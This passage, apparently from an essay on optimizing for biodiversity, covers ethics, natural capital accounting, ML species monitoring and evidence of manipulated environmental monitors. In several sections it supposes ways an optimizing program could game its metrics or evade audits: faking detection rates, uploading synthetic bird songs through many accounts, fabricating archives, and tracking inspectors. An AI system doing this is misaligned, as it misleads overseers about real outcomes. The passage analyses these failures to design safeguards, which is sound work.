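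The two views can also agree in practice. Gary Varner has argued that people who defend animal rights could support hunting where a herd would otherwise outgrow its food and starve. Leopold described mountains where people shot the wolves, and the deer then multiplied, stripped the vegetation and starved. An ecocentrist would object to the damage to the mountain and a sentientist to the starvation, so both would object to killing wolves to increase the number of deer.

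### What each optimizer would choose

A program must choose one of four plans for a hypothetical wetland. In the table, each early death counts as −1, and the three right-hand columns show each plan's yearly balance if a year of an adult's life counts as +10, +25 or +50.

| Plan | Adults | Early deaths a year | Balance at +10 | Balance at +25 | Balance at +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wetland wild | 1,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 | +5,000 | +30,000 |
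| Flood it and stock it with frogs | 10,000 | 400,000 | −300,000 | −150,000 | +100,000 |
| Drain it and pave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fence it and keep a few slow-breeding animals | 200 | 100 | +1,900 | +4,900 | +9,900 |

An agent that maximizes wildlife abundance would flood a wetland to increase the number of frogs, while one that minimizes suffering would pave it, because a place with no animals has no suffering and so gets a perfect score. Most sentientists would object to both, because they count enjoyment as well as suffering. Some also think that killing an animal wrongs it even if the killing is painless.

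A program that maximized the balance would choose the fenced park at +10, the wild wetland at +25 and the frogs at +50. The choice depends on a number that no biologist can currently measure, and the program would act on whatever value its designer had entered. An ecocentrist would leave the wetland wild in all three cases, and so would object to two of the program's choices. A sentientist would object to leaving it wild only if the lives there were bad on balance, or if another plan would clearly give animals better lives.

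A designer could replace the guessed values with a proxy, such as the level of a stress hormone in droppings. This would make small trials easier to judge, but a strong optimizer could exploit this quantity too, for example by breeding animals that produce less of the hormone but suffer just as much.

### Reasons for caution

People can take the suffering of wild animals seriously and still argue for leaving them alone. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) did much to start the modern animal movement, doubted that people should police nature. Given the human record, he thought any large-scale attempt would do more harm than good. Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves make a more detailed case in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Intractable* (2018), arguing that ecosystems are too complex for people to predict whether a large intervention would reduce suffering overall. For example, removing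 a predator may spare its prey a violent death but expose more of them to slow starvation.

Some managers have ecocentric reasons for refusing to intervene. In the early 1980s, an eye infection blinded many bighorn sheep in Yellowstone National Park. Officials declined to treat them because the disease was natural, and more than half the herd died. Rolston defended that decision, arguing that suffering in the wild is part of the process that shapes species. Treating the sheep would probably have prevented much suffering in the short term, but it might have saved animals with less resistance to the disease.

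Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. If a program leaves a wetland alone and researchers later find that most lives there are bad, people can still act. But draining the wetland would wipe out any species that lived nowhere else, and people couldn't bring them back if researchers later found that most lives there had been good. Animals continue to suffer while people gather evidence, but the case for delay is strong while it is uncertain even whether the average life is good or bad.

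Uncertainty about wild animals' welfare is equally a reason for caution about raising their abundance. Reintroducing animals, restoring habitat and feeding birds are also interventions, and they affect which animals will exist and how many of their young will die. Governments do these things partly to meet abundance goals, including one in the UN's 2022 Kunming-Montreal biodiversity framework.

Smaller interventions avoid some of these problems. European governments have cleared rabies from much of the continent by dropping vaccine baits for foxes, which spares foxes and other mammals a painful disease. Even this may have side effects, since more foxes may survive to eat voles or starve later. Combining vaccination with birth control could keep the number of foxes steady with fewer cubs dying young. An abundance index would not reflect this benefit, because the number of adult foxes would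 stay the same.

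## Natural capital accounts and the question of substitution

Natural capital accounts value a forest or a lake by what it supplies to people, whereas abundance indices count animals whether or not anyone benefits from them. Some economists add the value of nature to that of roads, machines and skills to get a single measure of national wealth. An optimizer that maximized this total would trade nature for other assets whenever their recorded value was greater. Whether people would be better off depends on how well those assets can replace what nature supplied.

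### Five accounts for one forest

The United Nations standard works through an example in an invented territory of 250 hectares, which contains a forest, a lake, cropland, a town, a wetland and a seagrass bed. The forest has five accounts for the year 2020:

1. Extent: the forest covers 40 hectares in January and 38 in December, because two hectares have become cropland.
2. Condition: ecologists measure seven variables, such as tree cover and soil carbon, and convert each to a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted average falls from 0.67 to 0.61.
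3. Services in physical terms: over the year, the forest supplies 140 cubic metres of wood, keeps 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air and receives 1,500 visits.
4. Services in money: accountants multiply these quantities by prices of 60 per cubic metre, 25 per tonne and 5 per visit. The total is 19,650 currency units.
5. Asset value: accountants estimate the services for each of the next 100 years, reduce later ones by a discount rate of 2% a year, and add them up.

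If S is the expected value of one year's services, the asset value is

V = S/1.02 + S/1.02² + … + S/1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 43.1 × S

In January, the accountants expected services worth 21,000 a year, so they valued the forest at about 905,000. By December, they expected 18,300 a year, and the forest's value had fallen to about 789,000. Worse condition reduced the value by 108,000 and the loss of two hectares by another 43,000, while higher expected prices for wood and carbon added 35,000.

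The total value of the territory's ecosystems rose by 51,000, or 1.4%, even though the forest, the wetland and the seagrass all deteriorated. Higher prices added 245,000, and without them the total would have fallen by 194,000. The seagrass lost almost a fifth of its condition score, but price rises kept its value within 1% of its starting level. The town's ecosystem also deteriorated slightly, yet its value rose by 8% because the accountants expected a larger population to use it for recreation.

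The standard uses exchange values, the prices at which people trade a service or could trade it. These leave out what a species' existence is worth to people who will never see it. The UN Statistical Commission adopted only the framework and the physical accounts as an international standard, and described the chapters on monetary valuation as recognized principles and recommendations. The standard also advises statisticians to publish the physical figures alongside the monetary values, which would help a reader notice the damaged seagrass, but an optimizer that received only the total could not detect the damage.

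### Inclusive wealth

Inclusive wealth is a broader measure of how well a society's assets can support people's lives, now and in the future:

inclusive wealth = Σ pᵢ Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the amount of an asset, such as hectares of mangrove, kilometres of road or years of schooling. Its shadow price, pᵢ, is the contribution one more unit would make to human well-being over time. Dialogue Earth describes this as a social value rather than a dollar price. A mangrove that protects a town from storms might be cheap to buy but have a high shadow price.

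The economist Partha Dasgupta argues that well-being across generations rises if and only if wealth per person, including natural capital, rises. Wealth per person can fall while gross domestic product (GDP) per person grows, because GDP counts the sale of timber but doesn't subtract the loss of the forest. He roughly estimates that wealth per person declined in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa between 1970 and 2000.

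The Dasgupta Review, written for the UK government and published in 2021, reports that produced capital (such as roads, buildings and machines) doubled per person worldwide between 1992 and 2014. Human capital per person, which includes health and education, rose by about 13%, but natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. World population grew by about a third over those years, so the total stock of natural capital fell by roughly 20%.

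Defra's *Business leaders put nature on boardroom agenda*, a May 2026 announcement from the UK environment department, values the country's natural capital at about £1.6 trillion. ABC Money's *UK net capital stock grows 1.8% to £6.1 trillion in 2025* (2026) reports that the UK's produced capital grew by 1.8% that year, to £6.1 trillion. If a program simply added the two figures, 13 more years of growth at that rate would offset the loss of all the country's natural capital.

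### Weak and strong sustainability

Nobody proposes that exchange, but economists disagree about how far people could go towards it. Supporters of weak sustainability think that other capital can generally make up for losses of natural capital. In Robert Solow's 1974 model, a society can keep its consumption constant forever while using up a finite resource, provided that produced capital substitutes for the resource easily enough. John Hartwick worked out in 1977 that the society has to invest all the rent from the resource, meaning the income left after extraction costs. Under Hartwick's rule, a country that earns £10 billion in rent from its oil would invest all of it in assets such as railways and factories.

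Herman Daly, a leading defender of strong sustainability, argued that produced and natural capital mostly work together and seldom replace each other. Once a sea has few fish left, for example, buying more boats will not increase the catch. Paul Ekins and colleagues developed the narrower idea of critical natural capital, the parts of nature, such as the ozone layer, that perform important functions nothing else can. This version of strong sustainability lets people exchange other natural capital for produced capital, such as a timber plantation for a school, but requires them to preserve critical natural capital.

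Eric Neumayer compared the two positions in his book *Weak versus Strong Sustainability* and concluded that evidence alone can't settle the dispute. Both are claims about what people will be able to replace in the future, including with technology that nobody has invented yet. He still found good reasons to preserve the natural systems that support life, because losing them could be disastrous and irreversible.

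### The substitution example

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one thing can replace another. Suppose that well-being, W, depends equally on made capital K and nature N, which both start at 100:

W = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½N^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ = 2, this becomes W = (½√K + ½√N)². When σ = 0.5, it becomes W = 2/(1/K + 1/N). Well-being starts at 100 in both cases, and the table shows how much made capital people need to keep it there as nature declines.

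| Nature left | Made capital needed, σ = 2 | Made capital needed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 122 | 133 |
| 60 | 150 | 300 |
| 51 | 165 | 2,550 |
| 50 | 167 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 400 | No amount is enough |

With an elasticity of substitution of 2, four times as much made capital (K) can make up for the complete loss of nature (N), because (½√400)² = 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, well-being stays below twice the level of nature however large K becomes, so once N falls to 50 or below, no amount of made capital can bring well-being back to 100.

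In the Dasgupta Review's figures, leaving human capital aside, K has doubled from 100 to 200 and N has fallen from 100 to 60. Well-being then rises to about 120 if σ = 2 but falls to about 92 if σ = 0.5. At an elasticity of about two-thirds, the gain in K offsets the loss of N.

Small changes are weak evidence about which elasticity is right. If nature declines by 1%, made capital has to rise from 100 to 101.01 to compensate with σ = 2, and to 101.02 with σ = 0.5. A researcher would need extremely precise data to tell whether people can replace all of nature (σ = 2) or not even half of it (σ = 0.5).

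### Estimates of the elasticity

Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2019), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, reviewed estimates of how far other forms of capital can replace nature in production. They found that most estimates do not stand up to scrutiny, and that accurate ones are even harder to produce for resources with no price or the wrong price. Their own evidence, from industrial energy use and farmland, suggests low to moderate substitutability.

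People also benefit from nature directly, for example through clean air and scenery. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, combined 735 pairs of average payment and average income from 396 survey studies that asked people what they would pay for environmental improvements. A 1% higher income was associated with a payment about 0.59% higher. In the model used in the substitution example, the elasticity of substitution is 1 divided by this number, or about 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22).

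That estimate favours weak sustainability, but it is an average of results that vary widely. The response to income was 0.28 in Asia and 0.82 in Europe, which implies elasticities of substitution of about 3.6 and 1.2. For the quarter of estimates with the highest incomes, the response was 1.91, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5. That group's margin of error is wide, but its central estimate matches the more pessimistic column of the table.

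Most of the surveys also asked about small projects. Drupp and colleagues assume that the answers hold for the whole planet, but concede that nature and market goods may relate differently at that scale. The amount people would pay to improve one of several local parks is a poor guide to what they would pay to keep the last one.

*Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* treats the elasticity of substitution as uncertain and derives discount rates for future ecosystem services from that. But uncertainty does not automatically make an optimizer cautious. Suppose a program considers elasticities of 2 and 0.5 equally likely, and has a plan that raises made capital to 1,000 but cuts nature to 10. Well-being would be 302.5 if the elasticity is 2 and 19.8 if it is 0.5, or about 161 on average. A program that maximized average well-being would adopt the plan, despite an even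 chance that well-being would fall by four-fifths.

### How an optimizer would misuse the prices

At the start of the substitution example, one unit of nature adds as much to well-being as one unit of made capital, so both have a shadow price of 1. These prices are correct only for small changes. A program that kept them fixed would exchange all 100 units of nature for 101 units of made capital, since recorded wealth would rise from 200 to 201. But well-being would fall to about 50 if σ = 2 and to zero if σ = 0.5.

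The same mistake could occur in the UN's territory. At December's average values, a hectare of lake is worth about 38,000 and a hectare of forest about 21,000, so a program using these averages would flood the forest. But visits account for 96% of the value of the lake's services, and doubling the lake's area would not double the number of visits.

Estimates of global losses have a related problem. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand urged to put nature on national balance sheet for green growth* (2026) reports World Bank estimates that nature-dependent sectors produce about $60 trillion a year, more than half of global GDP, and that a partial collapse of ecosystem services could cut global GDP by $2.7 trillion by 2030. Neither figure gives the cost of a complete collapse, and scaling up the estimate for a partial one would probably greatly underestimate it.

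Services without a price add nothing to the total value. The forest's account prices wood, climate regulation and visits, but not flood protection or pollination. Suppose a single-species plantation stored as much carbon as the forest, doubled the wood harvest and drove away every visitor. The value of annual services would rise from 19,650 to 20,550, even if the plantation supported no native animals and left the nearby town unprotected from floods.

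Discounting reduces the weight of distant losses. A loss of 1 million in a century counts as 138,000 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and as about 20,000 at 4%, the rate in the World Bank's global wealth accounts. The forest's account excludes anything that happens after 100 years. A high discount rate can also make it profitable to use up a slow-growing resource. If a forest's timber is worth 100,000 and grows by 2% a year, cutting only the growth brings in 2,000 a year, while felling everything and investing the money at 4% brings in 4,000.

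Destroying nature can also raise its recorded value, because scarcity raises its price. With σ = 0.5 and made capital fixed at 100, halving nature from 100 to 50 quadruples its shadow price relative to made capital. The recorded value of natural capital therefore doubles from 100 to 200, while well-being falls by a third. A program that maximized the value of natural capital at current prices would keep destroying nature. It is therefore risky to define strong sustainability as keeping the total money value of nature constant, because rising prices could hide a steady physical decline.

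### Rising shadow prices as a defence

Economists can reply that these are mistakes in applying the theory. A correct shadow price rises as nature becomes scarce, making each further exchange less attractive. If σ = 0.5, the shadow price of nature relative to made capital is (K/N)². It starts at 1, reaches 25 when N is 60 and K is 300, and reaches 2,500 when N is 51 and K is 2,550. A program that updated the price after every small step would reject any exchange that lowered well-being. The theory also excludes gains from scarcity, because it values changes in the amounts of assets and ignores changes in their prices.

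This defence succeeds if the shadow prices are correct at every step, because a program that maximized inclusive wealth would then maximize human well-being. But the designers would need to know how the price of nature changes when nature is much scarcer than it is today, and their evidence comes mainly from small changes under present conditions.

Existing accounts make little use of rising prices. The UN standard assumes constant prices by default, and the World Bank assumes that a hectare of forest supplies services of the same value every year for a century. Drupp and colleagues calculate how fast the value of ecosystem services should rise relative to market goods:

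price growth = 0.59 × (1.82% + 1.01%) ≈ 1.7% a year

GDP per person grew by 1.82% a year between 1993 and 2016, while ecosystem services declined by 1.01% a year. Raising the price of ecosystem services by 1.7% a year has the same effect as lowering their discount rate by 1.7 percentage points, so a loss a century from now would count about five times as much. For forests, the price rises more slowly, at 1.3% a year, but this would still raise the World Bank's value for forest services other than timber by about 40% (20 to 65%). If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, that value would rise by around 280%.

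The 1.01% is an average of five indicators, including forest area and air quality. The Living Planet Index has the steepest decline of the five, at 2.84% a year, and leaving it out would reduce the price growth from 1.7% to 1.4%. The dispute over a small number of rapidly declining animal populations therefore also affects the price of nature.

Prices may also rise too late to be a useful warning. Drupp and colleagues describe a version of the formula for services with a critical level, below which people's basic needs go unmet:

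price growth = 0.59 × (1.82% + 1.01% × E/(E − E_min))

E is the present level of the service and E_min is the critical level. When a service is at twice its critical level, its price rises by about 2.3% a year. If the service keeps declining by 1.01% a year, it will reach the critical level in about 69 years. Price growth reaches 7% a year only in the last decade or so before that point, which may be too late to restore a forest or a fishery. A program that looked further ahead could act sooner, but only if its designers knew the critical level. Drupp and colleagues add that if good management keeps services well above that level, the threshold has little effect on how fast their prices rise.

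### What human benefit leaves out

Even perfect shadow prices measure only what nature contributes to people. Natural capital accounts do best on the test of function. When accountants derive a service's value from a product's market price, they subtract the costs of supplying the product, leaving only the ecosystem's contribution. A meadow that depends on bought fertiliser and yearly replanting would therefore be worth less in the accounts than one that renews itself.

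On the other tests, a difference affects the accounts only if it changes a service. Replacing ten skylarks with ten common birds would raise the meadow's value if the new birds ate more pests and visitors didn't mind. An old forest and its replica have the same value if they supply the same wood, carbon storage and visits. In Elliot's example of the dunes, mining would therefore tend to come out ahead in the accounts, since the income from rutile could easily exceed the value of the services lost until the dunes were restored. Killing and replacing the voles each month would not affect the meadow's value, and a tonne of hay is worth the same whether villagers or a contractor cut it.

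Prices based on willingness to pay also depend on the income of the people who benefit. At the average response to income that Drupp and colleagues found, a community with a tenth of another's income would pay only about a quarter as much for the same service. A program that compared sites by these prices would tend to put damage where people are poor. A designer could correct this by giving poorer people's payments more weight, but how much more is a value judgement.

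Inclusive wealth can count more than the UN's accounts do, because people may be better off for knowing that a species exists. Counting this benefit would bring it closer to Norton's broad version of human interests. But it would protect a species only as long as people cared about it, and Rolston's beggar's-tick, which hardly anyone has heard of, would have a shadow price close to zero.

A designer who shares Leopold's or Rolston's view would have to add constraints. The physical accounts could supply some of them, because they record extent and condition separately from money. For example, a program might maximize asset value only among plans in which no natural ecosystem shrinks or loses condition. The invented territory would fail this test for the year, even though its total value rose. Ekins's critical natural capital also supplies constraints, but they are based on what people can't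 do without, so an ecocentrist would need further limits to protect species and places that people could easily spare. All these constraints protect only what ecologists measure. The forest's condition score includes the number of tree species but no animals, so a program could meet the constraints even if the forest had no birds.

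## Machine-learning monitoring and whether the numbers can be trusted

Constraints and indices are only as reliable as the measurements behind them, and ecologists can visit only a small share of the land that a national programme would score. Sensors and software that identifies species can cover far more. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) describes how AI can extract information from microphones, satellites, camera traps (cameras triggered by passing animals) and environmental DNA (genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air). Turning data from any of these sensors into an index takes several steps of software and statistics, and an optimizer could exploit errors in each step.

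### From a skylark's song to an index

Suppose a county wants to know how many of its 1,000 hay meadows have skylarks, so it puts microphones in 100 of them for five mornings. It analyses the recordings with BirdNET, a widely used program that identifies more than 6,500 bird species by sound. BirdNET cuts the audio into three-second clips and converts each into a spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's pitch changes over time. It then scores how well each clip matches each species, from 0 to 1, and an analyst discards scores below a threshold. *Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions*, which ran nearly 10 million clips through BirdNET, stresses that the resulting labels are predictions, not definite identifications.

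The next step corrects for missed birds. If a microphone has a 30% chance of picking up the skylarks in an occupied meadow on any one morning, it will miss them on all five mornings 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If it detects skylarks in 50 meadows, the estimate is therefore about 60 occupied meadows. If the daily chance were only 10%, detections in just 25 meadows would give about the same estimate. A program that made skylarks seem harder to detect could report the same total after detecting them in half as many meadows.

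A model then predicts which of the other 900 meadows have skylarks. If the sampled meadows are typical, about 600 of the county's meadows have skylarks, but if somebody put the microphones in the best meadows, the true number is lower. The county divides the estimate by an earlier one and averages the ratio with the ratios for other species.

Other sensors need similar corrections. A camera trap may photograph the same deer ten times. Environmental DNA can reveal a newt that nobody has seen, but a stream may have carried the DNA from elsewhere, and finding it doesn't show how many newts there are. Satellites cover every meadow and, according to Xu and colleagues, can photograph a buffalo, but they won't find a skylark's nest.

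### How accurate the classifiers are

*BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* (Fairbairn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2025) compared BirdNET with two experts on 930 minutes of audio from a rooftop in Munich. The experts identified 23 species. With default settings, BirdNET listed all of them and 70 others. With the best settings, it listed 20 species, 18 of which the experts had identified. One of the two extra species, the song thrush, turned out to be present.

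The tuned result probably overstates accuracy somewhat, because Fairbairn and colleagues chose the best of 1,944 combinations of settings using the same recordings on which they report its accuracy. The best threshold also varies widely. It was 0.8 for the full Munich species list, whereas *Bioacoustic Detection of Wolves Using AI (BirdNET, Cry-Wolf and BioLingual)* chose 0.002, at which BirdNET found 204 of 260 howls. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% probability that the animal is there.

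Newer models cover more species. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind model trained on 14,597 species. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.908 on a benchmark of recordings from unattended microphones. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a clip containing a species higher for that species than a clip without it. *MetaPerch* (Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer, 2026) reports almost the same ROC-AUC, 0.906, for a related model, but that model's average precision, which falls when false detections rank above true ones, was only 0.44 out of 1.

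Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real occurrences that the software reports. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are. In *AVISNet*, Velasco-Montero, Solís-Martín and colleagues (2026) built small models to detect birds in Doñana National Park in Spain, designed to run on the recording device. On field recordings, the models' F1 scores were 0.56–0.72 for lists of species but only 0.29–0.39 for individual calls. An index based on which species are present can therefore be much more reliable than one based on how often each species calls.

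### Rare species and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false detections when a species is rare. Suppose it detects the species in 95% of the clips that contain it (95% sensitivity) and gives a false alarm in 1% of the clips that don't (99% specificity). The table shows the average results for 10,000 clips.

| Clips with the species | True detections | False detections | Total | Share that are true |
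|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 1,040 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 194 | 49% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

When 0.1% of the clips contain the species, only about 9% of detections are true. If the species then disappeared from the site, total detections would fall by only about 9%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a windy week. Improving sensitivity hardly helps, and specificity would have to rise to about 99.99% for 90% of detections to be true.

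Statisticians can correct for false alarms if they know how often these occur:

true share = (detected share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the third row, this gives (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the species has gone and the false-alarm rate at this site is 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula gives about 0.11%, so the species appears slightly more common than before. An optimizer scored on this estimate could keep the estimate for a rare bird from falling after the bird has gone by encouraging a common bird with a similar song.

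Checking the detections by ear works better but takes a lot of time. *Divergent responses of native predators to severe wildfire and biological invasion*, a study of forest owls, reviewed at least 200 hours of audio a year for each species to choose thresholds meant to keep false positives below 1% for each week of recording. If each of the 336 species on the Doñana list needed as much checking, the park would need about 67,000 hours a year.

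### Where the training data come from

Developers train these classifiers largely on recordings that volunteers upload to websites such as Xeno-Canto and iNaturalist. Chasmai and colleagues note that volunteers tend to record popular species near towns, usually pointing the microphone at one animal. Monitoring projects more often leave microphones in rainforests or wetlands, where many animals call at once and rare species matter most. MetaPerch's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.97 on the easiest set of test recordings to 0.80 on one from Peru.

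The imbalance between groups of animals is even larger. Perch 2.0's training data contain about 1.37 million recordings of birds and 15,389 of mammals, and its developers removed all bat recordings because the model's spectrograms can't represent bat calls. BirdNET doesn't cover 14 of the species on the Doñana list, so an index built from its results would omit them.

A classifier may also rely on a bird's surroundings. Chasmai and colleagues trained MetaPerch to predict where and in what season each recording was made, and which other species were in the background. This improved its results, especially in Peru, but they warn that some associations between species and their surroundings may reflect biases in the data rather than ecology. For example, if a model had learned to associate running water with dippers, a manager could increase the number of dippers reported by moving the microphone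 closer to the stream.

Mislabelled records distort data on rare species the most. Suppose a website has 100,000 recordings of a common warbler and 100 of a rare one that sounds similar. If volunteers label just 0.1% of the common warblers as the rare species, half of the recordings labelled as the rare species will be wrong. Van Merriënboer and colleagues used only iNaturalist recordings with "research-grade" status, which depends on users agreeing about the identification. This is a reasonable filter for honest mistakes but a weak one against a program that controls many accounts. Such a program could upload synthetic skylark songs, give their location as meadows that have no skylarks, and confirm its own identifications.

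### Maps of places that nobody has sampled

Satellites help extend field results to unsampled land. Gassert, Mazzarello and Hyde (2022), in *Global 100m Projections of Biodiversity Intactness for the years 2017-2020*, fitted models to the PREDICTS field database and used them to score the world's land in squares about 100 metres wide. The inputs include cropland, buildings, roads, population, night-time lights and recent loss of tree cover. Gassert and colleagues say the map will not fully capture the effects of poaching, disease, pollution or introduced species, and advise caution in reading it at the local scale.

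The model's coefficients show what could happen if an optimizer ignored this advice. Recent tree loss lowers a square's predicted abundance by about 14% but raises its predicted similarity to an undisturbed community. In a wood surrounded by farmland, losing all the trees would raise a predicted similarity of 0.30 to about 0.38. The intactness score multiplies abundance by similarity, so it would rise by about 7% if nothing else changed. The positive coefficient probably reflects where clearing tends to happen rather than its effect on wildlife. This hardly affects a global map, but a program searching for ways to raise the score could find it and cut down the wood. Switching off nearby streetlights would also raise the score, whether or not any animals returned.

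At 10,000 random points, the scores differed by an average of 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1, from those on the earlier map by Newbold and colleagues. Even close agreement would not have ruled out an error in the PREDICTS data, which both maps rely on.

### When the people being measured control the monitor

The best evidence of manipulated environmental monitoring comes from air pollution, because satellites provide a second measurement that local officials can't easily alter. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare scheduled and unscheduled days at 1,193 American sites that measure airborne particles once every six days. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance, and counties that exceed the pollution limits face costly restrictions.

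Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% in counties where the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit. There was no gap near monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared from other places after their monitors were retired. The results suggest that polluters reduced emissions on monitored days. Local governments may have helped, since they were 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings on those days.

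The monitors in Zou's study gave correct readings for unrepresentative days. Officials can also avoid a bad reading by switching a monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou found that a monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

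China's air pollution readings were suspect before cities automated their monitoring. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the day a city automated. They found an immediate and lasting 35% rise in reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). If the automatic readings were accurate, the earlier reports had been about 26% too low. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after automation, which suggests that the false figures had left them less protected.

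Automation didn't end the manipulation. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government handed the stations to six private firms and paid them itself, so that cities couldn't influence the firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving their assigned firm other contracts. The probability that a city had given its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, pollution fell according to the firm's stations but not according to satellites. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65–130% of any improvement from the reform in these cities. The calculation is rough, and satellite readings are less precise than those on the ground, but the firms clearly weren't always independent of the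 cities they monitored.

Honest efforts can also concentrate around the monitors. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that used satellite data to measure how China's automation of pollution monitoring affected pollution at different distances from a monitor. The reduction shrank with distance and approached zero beyond 120 kilometres. Similarly, a land manager judged by fixed survey plots could restore those plots and neglect the land between them.

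### Fish on dead coral

An accurate, representative measurement can rise without the ecosystem recovering. Young reef fish drift in the open ocean, then use sound to find a reef to settle on. For *Acoustic enrichment can enhance fish community development on degraded coral reef habitat* (2019), Gordon, Radford and colleagues built 33 small reefs from dead coral rubble on the Great Barrier Reef. Loudspeakers on some of the reefs played recordings of a healthy reef every night for 40 days. The other reefs had dummy loudspeakers or none.

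The reefs with sound ended up with twice as many young fish as the others and 50% more species. Dummy loudspeakers made no difference to either count, so the fish were responding to the sound and not the equipment. Forty days is far too short for a coral reef to regrow, so a program scored on fish abundance or richness could report success while the reef was still rubble. Without the loudspeakers, some of the fish might have settled on the natural reefs 25 metres away, in which case the lagoon as a whole gained fewer fish than the reefs with sound did.

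Gordon and colleagues propose playback as a supplement to habitat restoration. They give good reasons to think it could help, since fish perform functions that a damaged reef needs, and a growing fish community makes noise that may attract more fish. *Soundscape enrichment increases larval settlement rates for the brooding coral Porites astreoides* found that playback also encourages coral larvae to settle, so it may help to rebuild the habitat itself. But playback can attract only larvae that are already nearby, and they still have to survive after settling. A program maximizing the fish count would leave the loudspeakers on indefinitely, even after they stopped helping the coral, when a manager who wants a living reef would turn them off.

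### Which safeguards would hold

Random audits work well against widespread falsification. If a program falsifies 50 of 1,000 sites, inspectors who visit 50 at random have about a 93% chance of visiting at least one falsified site. If it falsifies only five, the chance falls to about 23%, and five extreme values could be enough to raise an uncapped index. Zou's findings also show that the timing must be unpredictable. The agency had considered random monitoring days but judged them too costly to administer. More frequent monitoring also helps. Zou found no significant gap at sites monitored every third day, but he estimates that six-day schedules save about $12 million a year, a quarter of the network's total cost.

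If the optimizer also ran the monitoring, audits would still work as long as people outside its control chose the sites and dates and did the inspections. The audits would fail if the optimizer could read the inspectors' travel bookings, or if it could reward the inspectors the way the Chinese cities rewarded their monitors.

Satellites exposed the manipulation in both countries because the officials had no access to them. Wildlife monitoring has no equally good second source, since a satellite can confirm that a meadow is still grass but not that skylarks nest in it. A second network of microphones would help, but it needs a different owner, because a program that operated both networks could falsify their data consistently. It also needs a different classifier. Velasco-Montero and colleagues used BirdNET to select and label most of their training clips, so their models may share some of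 its mistakes. If their models and BirdNET both detected a rare bird, that would be weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person who had seen the bird.

A held-out measure is a quantity that evaluators record but leave out of the objective. On the rubble reefs, the area of live coral would be a good choice, because loudspeakers can raise the fish count within weeks without changing the coral area. Audits and extra cameras would not expose the problem, since the fish are really there. A held-out measure loses its value if designers repeatedly reject plans that do badly on it, because the search then selects for plans that satisfy it too. The measure also has to come from data the program doesn't collect.

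Publishing raw data lets outsiders repeat the analysis with other thresholds and classifiers. It can also expose missing data. Mu and colleagues identified suspicious monitors by comparing the timing of shutdowns with public pollution alerts. For wildlife, the raw data are the recordings and photographs, not lists of detections. Devices that identify birds on site can save power and storage by sending only their detections, but if they delete the audio, nobody can check a doubtful skylark detection later. Open data offer the least protection when the optimizer runs the monitoring, because it could publish a complete, consistent archive of fabricated recordings. An inspector could still discover the absence of skylarks by visiting the meadow.

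## Software that already optimizes for biodiversity

Conservation planners have used optimizers for years. *Software for prioritizing conservation actions based on probabilistic information* reports that optimization tools are now common in choosing protected areas because they can handle large amounts of data on species and costs and give repeatable results. These tools show what happens when a measure of biodiversity is the objective, although each can take only a few kinds of action.

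### Choosing land for reserves

The most widely used of these tools is Marxan, according to Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*. It divides a region into planning units and looks for the cheapest set of units that meets a target for every species:

minimize Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ Tⱼ for every species j

Here xᵢ is 1 if unit i becomes a reserve and 0 if it doesn't, cᵢ is the unit's cost, aᵢⱼ is the amount of species j in the unit, and Tⱼ is the target for that species. This is called the minimum-set problem. In *Incorporation of human–wildlife interactions in ecosystem-based management*, for example, the targets were 30% or 50% of the habitat of guitarfish, a group of endangered rays.

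Suppose a planner must choose among four sites, and the target for each species is one protected site.

| Site | Cost | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 6 | Skylark, orchid, newt, bat |
| Wood | 3 | Newt, bat |
| Heath | 2 | Skylark, orchid |
| Quarry | 4 | Snail |

The wood, heath and quarry together meet every target at a cost of 9, while the meadow and quarry would cost 10. The cheapest plan therefore excludes the meadow, even though it has the most species.

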